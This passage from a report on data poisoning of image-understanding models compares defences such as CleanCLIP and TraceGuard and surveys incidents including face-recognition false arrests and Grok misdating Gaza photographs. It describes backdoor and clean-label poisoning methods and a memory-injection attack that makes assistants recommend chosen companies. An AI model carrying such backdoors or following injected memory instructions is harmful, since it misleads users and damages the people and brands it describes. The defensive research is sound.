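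The researchers expect the method to be weaker on charts and abstract text, where such features are hard to list, and they note that an attacker could target the language model through the caption. A persuasive clean-label pair might also pass. For example, if a photograph of a salad has a caption about a nutritious meal, the language model will list vegetables, which the picture contains.

### Repair after training

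A company that downloads a finished model cannot filter its training data, but it can train the model further on data of its own. Ordinary further training did little against the backdoors that Bansal and colleagues planted. One that had succeeded 99.9 percent of the time still succeeded 99.8 percent of the time after more matching of clean pictures and captions. Their repair method, CleanCLIP, adds a second task:

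training error = λ₁ × (error in matching pictures with captions) + λ₂ × (error in matching each picture, and each caption, with an altered copy of itself)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two tasks. The first task preserves the model's ability to match pictures with text. The second requires the model to recognise a picture from its content alone, without a caption, which weakens the link between a trigger and the attacker's words. Training on the second task alone removed the backdoors but also cut accuracy by about a third.

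The researchers also planted a backdoor in OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The backdoor made the model label pictures with a visible patch as "banana". CleanCLIP, using 250,000 clean pairs, reduced the share of patched pictures given that label from 94.6 to 17 percent. The model's accuracy was 59.6 percent before the attack, 58.4 percent after it and 57 percent after CleanCLIP.

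The repair also depends on having enough clean data. For a model pretrained on only 3 million pairs, 100,000 clean pairs cut the success rate of the same kind of backdoor to about 10 percent, but 10,000 pairs left it at 53 percent. CleanCLIP also did badly on some attacks that use no trigger. When Ishmam and Thomas poisoned a model to confuse dogs with boats and trains with zebras, the train error ranked first 55 percent of the time before the repair and 69 percent after it.

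### Tests on clean-label poison

Most of these tests used false captions, which a human reviewer could in principle catch. Three of the defences were also tested against a clean-label backdoor, in which the trigger appears only on correctly captioned pictures. In the CleanCLIP version, the patch was on real pictures of bananas. TraceGuard was tested against Shadowcast, which has no trigger.

| Defence | When it acts | Clean-label poison in its tests | Attack success, before → after |
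|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | Before training | Shadowcast | 97.2% → 0.2% |
| SafeCLIP | During pretraining | Trigger on correctly captioned pictures | 58.3% → 0% |
| Optimal-transport matching | During pretraining | Trigger on correctly captioned pictures | 71.0% → 0% |
| Semantic Shield | During training | None | – |
| CleanCLIP | After training | Trigger on correctly captioned pictures | 83.6% → 11.1% |

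The rows come from different datasets and poison rates, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. The Semantic Shield tests used a visible patch, two nearly invisible patterns and plain mismatches with no added pattern, all with false captions. CleanCLIP's better-known result, the drop from 94.6 to 17 percent, also comes from a visible patch with false captions. TraceGuard's tests also included the clean-label backdoor by Guo and colleagues, but that attack succeeded only 4.4 percent of the time without any defence, so the test is weak evidence of how well the filter works.

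### When cleaning backfires

Clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, some poisoned examples taught a model little or nothing by themselves, but planted a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind. In a small model that reads handwritten digits, adding the clean examples raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8 to 60.5 percent.

The proposed explanation is that the trigger and the task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so nothing in those examples links the planted behaviour to the trigger in particular. Clean examples show the same task without the trigger or the behaviour. The trigger is then the only difference between the two sets, so the model learns to respond to it.

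An auditor who trained a test model on a suspicious batch alone might find nothing wrong, even though the batch would be harmful in the full dataset. Retraining on the full dataset without the batch is a safer test.

This is a reason for caution, but not evidence that the defences above fail. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and the digit program, and did not test any filter or repair method on the backdoors. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated data mostly did little or nothing. Other studies have found that clean data weakens poison or makes no difference, as in the tests where 250 documents were enough at every model size. CleanCLIP also adds its clean data after the poisoned training, whereas Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data together.

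Repair can also fail because the supposedly clean data still contains poison. Yang and colleagues report that CleanCLIP's method can then make an attack more successful, because it groups the triggered pictures together and makes them easier to link to the false captions. Bansal and colleagues had found only that the method was ineffective against three of their four backdoors when the data was poisoned.

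Discarding clean data can also make an attack more successful. In a single-run test of ToxicTextCLIP, the attack succeeded 81 percent of the time with no filtering, 92 percent after filtering with TraceGuard, and 94 percent after the researchers randomly removed only clean examples. The share of poison removed is therefore a poor guide to safety. A builder should measure the model's behaviour after cleaning, but that requires some idea of what the attacker wanted.

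### Skew towards groups and brands

The published tests of these five defences mostly checked whether a model gave a picture the attacker's label, retrieved the attacker's caption or produced the attacker's words. None of them measured a gap between groups of people, or how often or how favourably a model mentions a brand.

The closest test used the attack from *Shadow-Activated Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, which was designed to insert promotional slogans. TraceGuard removed 99 percent of the poisoned examples, along with 16 percent of the clean ones, and cut the attack's success rate by 95 percentage points. The attack counted as successful if the attacker's content appeared in the answer, so the test would not have detected a colder tone towards a company or a lower place in a list of recommendations.

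Bias planted without a trigger would probably be harder to filter out. If somebody added thousands of genuine, accurately captioned photographs of men to make a model associate a job title more strongly with men, SafeCLIP would class many of the pairs as safe because their captions match the pictures. Optimal-transport matching would have no false captions to correct.

A filter could also introduce a skew. In the unpoisoned mixture of four equal-sized sources, TraceGuard removed 41 percent of the examples from one source and 6 percent from another. Li and colleagues warn that such differences can change the make-up of the remaining data. They also note that unusual but harmless examples can get extreme scores, and these are likely to include pictures of small minorities or little-known brands. If most of a dataset's pictures of one group came from the source that lost 41 percent, the filter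 would remove a much larger share of that group's pictures than of other people's. Builders can check for this by counting the pictures of each group and brand before and after filtering.

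## What has happened to deployed systems and the people they misdescribed

Deployed image-understanding systems have labelled Black people as apes, pointed police towards innocent people and made honest posts look like lies. The published accounts attribute these errors to unrepresentative training data, poor pictures and careless use, or give no cause, and none reports poisoning. People have manipulated deployed text systems, though not always through training data.

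### Image failures with no known poisoning

| System | What it did | People harmed | What is known of the cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, 2015 | Labelled pictures of two Black people "gorillas" | The two people, and Black users generally | Too few photographs of Black people in the training data, according to two former employees | Apology; Google blocked the label |
| Facebook video prompts, 2021 | Offered viewers of a video of Black men more "videos about primates" | The men in the video, and Black users generally | Facebook said it was investigating | Apology; Facebook switched the feature off |
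| Rite Aid's face recognition, 2012–2020 | Wrongly matched shoppers with suspected shoplifters | Shoppers, disproportionately people of colour | Poor reference pictures and no accuracy checks, according to a US government complaint | Five-year ban |
| Face recognition in Detroit police work | Put innocent people forward as possible suspects | Three Black people known by 2024 | False matches that police did not properly check | Two settlements and new police rules |
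| Grok and other chatbots, 2025–2026 | Gave news pictures the wrong place or date | People who had published genuine pictures | Unknown | Public accusations of deception |

In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google's new photo app had labelled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas", a word long used as a racist insult. Two former employees told The New York Times that Google had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people, and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release to reveal the problem (*Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023). On this account, the label came from ordinary bias rather than data poisoning.

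Google stopped its Photos app from labelling anything a gorilla. Eight years later, The New York Times tested the app on 44 pictures. The app found the cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, chimpanzees, baboons, orangutans or monkeys. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app had the same gap, and Apple declined to comment.

Blocking the label prevents the insult, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the model still confuses people with apes. According to a former employee, the problem came up again at Google when its Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal tests, and engineers fixed it before release. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* described other offensive labels. In response, a Google representative said that models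 learn from real-world data and that even an accurate model may amplify the biases in it.

Facebook's "Primates" prompt appeared on a *Daily Mail* video of an encounter between a white man and a group of Black men. WNYC's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021) reports that the company called the prompt an "unacceptable error". The video had been online for more than a year by then, although the report doesn't say when the prompt first appeared. The case is evidence that such insults reach the public, but without a published cause it doesn't show how they arise.

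### False matches in shops and police work

Face recognition turns a face into features and looks for similar features in stored photographs. It doesn't write descriptions, so any harm depends on what people do with the match.

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave and accused them of shoplifting, sometimes in front of their families. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were.

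In its complaint, the FTC blames the reference pictures and Rite Aid's management. Rite Aid had stored tens of thousands of pictures, many of poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The program compared new faces with these pictures but was not trained on them. The company also never asked its suppliers how well they had tested the technology. In its guidance on the case, the FTC adds that Rite Aid kept telling employees to act on matches although it had no reasonable basis for believing that any given match was accurate. Rite Aid settled the case, so these remain allegations.

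In Detroit, false face recognition matches led to arrests. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented one of the people arrested, Robert Williams, and its *Williams v. City of Detroit* gives his side's account. Detroit police took a blurry still from a shop's video of a 2018 watch theft and sent it to the state police. The state police's search returned Williams's expired driving licence photograph as a possible match, and Detroit police put his picture in a photo lineup. A security contractor picked him from the lineup, but had not seen the theft and knew only the same poor video. A detective applied for an arrest warrant without mentioning these weaknesses. In January 2020, officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for 30 hours.

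A lineup of this kind partly repeats the evidence from the program's match. The program picks a photograph because the face resembles the suspect's, so a witness is likely to see the resemblance too.

Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 in June 2024 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the other terms. Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result or on a lineup that directly follows one. They must also review every case since 2017 in which they used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant, and a court can enforce the agreement for four years.

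The other two known Detroit cases ended differently. Michael Oliver received $110,000 in *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, according to Kamani (2026). Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested over a carjacking, lost her suit in August 2025, though her lawyer planned to appeal. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the carjacking victim had picked her from a lineup that police assembled after a face recognition search. The judge called the arrest troubling but ruled that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

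By June 2026, the number of US wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition had passed a dozen, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Kylese Perryman of Minnesota, one of the people who sued, spent five days in jail and 30 on home monitoring. His lawyers say a home video showed him at a party at the time of the crime, and that he has tattoos while the suspect had none. CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology* reports that the city has agreed to pay him and change its practices.

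Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. She alleges in her complaint, described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, that she lost her home, car and belongings while in custody.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a fraudulent cheque. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based solely on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. Osorio alleges that the detective relied on the face recognition match alone, whereas the officer in Woodruff's case also had the victim's choice from the lineup. That difference may explain why Osorio's suit survived and Woodruff's did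 not, even though both arrests began with a false match.

### Chatbots and news photographs

A chatbot that misidentifies a news photograph can damage the reputation of whoever published the photograph. In August 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, about a photograph of an emaciated girl. Grok replied that it showed a Yemeni child in 2018. But a photographer for the news agency AFP had taken it in Gaza City a few days earlier, and the girl was nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas.

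Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) report in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that after Grok's error, critics accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the picture, of spreading disinformation. Internet users accused the newspaper *Libération* of manipulation after Grok made a similar error about another AFP photograph. Grok eventually acknowledged its mistake about Dawwas, then repeated it the next day.

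Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed the picture in Yemen, even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles. Both models may have done so because they had learned to link pictures of starving children with the earlier famine in Yemen, much as other models reported three stripes on a four-striped shoe. Nobody has published a test of this, and the chatbots may instead have relied on something they found online.

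Grok misidentified more than one photograph from Gaza. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) traced a false claim that a front-page photograph showed Iraq in 2014 to Grok's answers. The German broadcaster DW checked a photograph of a two-year-old boy that Grok had dated to Yemen in 2016. Many users had repeated Grok's answer in replies to a post that included the picture. Such errors also harm the people photographed, because viewers who believe Grok's answers dismiss real suffering as old news from another country.

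In 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism showed seven chatbots ten pictures by photojournalists and asked for the location, date and source of each. None got these right consistently, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* (2025). Chatbots have also mistaken fake pictures for real ones. An AFP analysis published by RNZ (2025) found that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had called a picture of a protest genuine, although it was made with Gemini.

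The errors continued in 2026. Chandra's *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (2026) documents that Grok gave three conflicting origins for one video of an attack on an Iranian school. *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that Grok also described a real photograph of the fire as AI-generated.

From February 2026, Full Fact put neutrally worded questions about online claims to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, many of them about pictures and videos. This is a count, not an error rate. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said its current website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. Some errors may therefore have come from the text of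 a post rather than from misreading the picture.

Systems can also judge the same image differently. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph of a White House dinner authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Copilot said there was not enough evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026).

### Deliberate manipulation of text systems

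On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) recounts how a coordinated group fed Tay racist and inflammatory messages. Within 16 hours, and after more than 96,000 tweets, Tay was producing Holocaust denial and racist statements. Microsoft shut it down and apologised.

Of the three text cases, Tay comes closest to poisoning in the strict sense, because people deliberately supplied data from which the system learned. But Microsoft, which said the group had exploited a vulnerability, never disclosed the technical details, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much users had prompted it to write.

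The Pravda network is a set of more than 180 fraudulent news websites that promote Russian government views. Hershkovitz reports more than 1,900 links to these sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, nearly four in five in the Russian and Ukrainian editions. Some of the network's Wikipedia edits added defamatory or misleading claims to biographies of Ukrainian and Western officials. Many language datasets draw on Wikipedia, so this material could reach a model's training data.

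Hershkovitz concludes that the operation does poison the training data of models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. His evidence is that these systems showed no warnings when people asked about the network's content, which does not establish how the content got into the systems. ExecutiveGov cites research by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, which found popular chatbots citing the network's sites. These citations are weak evidence of poisoned training data because a chatbot can cite a page it has just found in a web search. Testing the same models with web access switched off would be more informative.

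The network's influence on chatbots may also be limited. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested popular chatbots on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

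In February 2026, Microsoft described attempts to make AI assistants recommend particular companies. TechRadar's *If someone can inject instructions or spurious facts into your AI's memory* explains the method. A web page offers a "Summarize with AI" button that contains a hidden instruction. When a user clicks it, the instruction enters the assistant's memory, the notes it keeps about that user between conversations. Weeks later, when the user asks for advice, the assistant recommends the company named in the instruction.

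The attack Microsoft called "AI Recommendation Poisoning" stores an instruction in a user's AI assistant without changing the training data or the model. It affects only users whose assistants have stored the instruction, and deleting the instruction should end it. Microsoft said it had found numerous real-world attempts, but that doesn't show how many people received bad advice.

| Case | What the manipulators supplied | Did it touch training data? | Who could meet the result |
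|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Abusive messages to a chatbot that learned from its users | Yes, as far as Tay learned from the messages | Anyone who read its tweets |
| Pravda network | False news sites and links to them on Wikipedia | Possibly; live web search could also explain the chatbots' citations | Anyone who asked about the subjects |
| Planted recommendations, 2026 | Hidden instructions that assistants stored in memory | No | Users who had clicked the button |

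### Whether anyone has poisoned an image system in use

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Hershkovitz's book, published in April 2026, lists four "real-world" cases of data poisoning, but none is a poisoned image-understanding system in public use. Two of them, Tay and the Pravda network, concern text. The other two are research demonstrations. One is the work by Carlini and colleagues on Wikipedia and LAION, and the other is a 2018 experiment in which researchers corrupted the data behind a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, though no patient received a wrong dose.

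The book also says that several recent poisoning incidents at public model repositories trace back to commercial firms with links to governments. This claim is hard to check because the passage doesn't name the incidents and cites mostly surveys and demonstrations of attacks. It also doesn't identify a group or brand that was harmed.

Artists deliberately publish poisoned pictures. Hershkovitz mentions Nightshade, a tool they use to deter unauthorised collection and copying of their work. It targets image generators, and a model trained on such pictures might draw badly, but that is different from a VLM that disparages a group or brand.

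A list like Hershkovitz's can include only attacks that someone has noticed and published, and deliberate poisoning is hard to prove. Facebook, for example, announced an investigation into its case in 2021, but the announcement alone is not evidence for or against an attack. The 2026 record contains no confirmed case that contradicts the 2023 statement, but it cannot rule out that an attack has happened.

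### How people measure the damage

The simplest sign of reputational damage is a withdrawn feature. Google's block on primate labels had lasted eight years when the newspaper tested it. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but feared the reputational risk of another error. A withdrawal shows how much a company fears a mistake, but it is little guide to the harm done to people like Alciné, who said he would never trust the technology again. It also slightly inconveniences other users, who lose a working search for monkeys.

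Regulators' orders are more specific. Rite Aid may not use face recognition for surveillance for five years, and must delete the collected pictures and any algorithms developed from them. But orders can be slow to arrive, as Rite Aid stopped using the system in 2020 and the FTC did not announce the settlement until December 2023.

The compensation people receive for harm depends on the law and the evidence as well as on the injury. Williams received $300,000 after 30 hours in custody, while Woodruff's suit failed although the judge found her time in jail troubling. The defendants in the suits by Williams, Osorio and Lipps are police officers and the cities that employ them. Lipps alleges in her complaint that the match came from Clearview AI's software, but she is suing Fargo and its detective. Settlements of this kind reflect the operator's liability and don't measure any loss of trust in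 the software's maker.

None of these measures would detect a loss of trust in a brand that people don't report, so surveys are used to look for it. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* cites a survey of 1,000 consumers by Skyword, a content marketing agency, in which 29 percent said they would believe a company over an AI answer that contradicted it. Skyword sells content that companies buy when they worry about such answers, so it benefits from alarming results. The survey also asked people what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do, and it did not cover AI descriptions of images.

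Marketers quoted in the same article disagree about whether a rival could cause such damage. Jordan Parkes, who runs the research company ZeroClick Labs, says competitors "can definitely trash your reputation". Charlie Terry, who runs the agency CEEK, says it is far harder than many people assume, particularly against established brands, because models combine many sources. Both sell services in this market, and neither cites an experiment. The test in which planted criticism of OpenAI changed a chatbot's tone partly supports Parkes, though the researchers put that criticism directly into the tuning data.

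A better measure would compare people who saw a skewed description with similar people who did not:

damage = change in trust among people who saw it − change in trust among people who did not

Suppose the share of people who trust a kettle maker falls from 60 to 50 percent among users of a poisoned shopping assistant, and from 60 to 57 percent among other shoppers over the same months. The assistant's false description would account for about 7 points of the fall, and something else, such as a product recall, for the other 3. The comparison works only if trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which is easiest to arrange by assigning people to them at random.

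An experiment could test whether poisoned picture descriptions change people's opinions by randomly assigning participants to read either a clean model's or a poisoned model's descriptions of the same photographs, then asking what they think of the people or brand shown. Xu and colleagues did not measure this in their tests of Shadowcast.

The incidents with Grok are weaker evidence that readers believe such answers. Users who repeated its false date for the Gaza photograph or accused Caron treated its answers as proof, but many of them may already have doubted the pictures and welcomed an answer that fit their view. In that case, they gained an argument without changing their opinion, though Caron's reputation could suffer either way.
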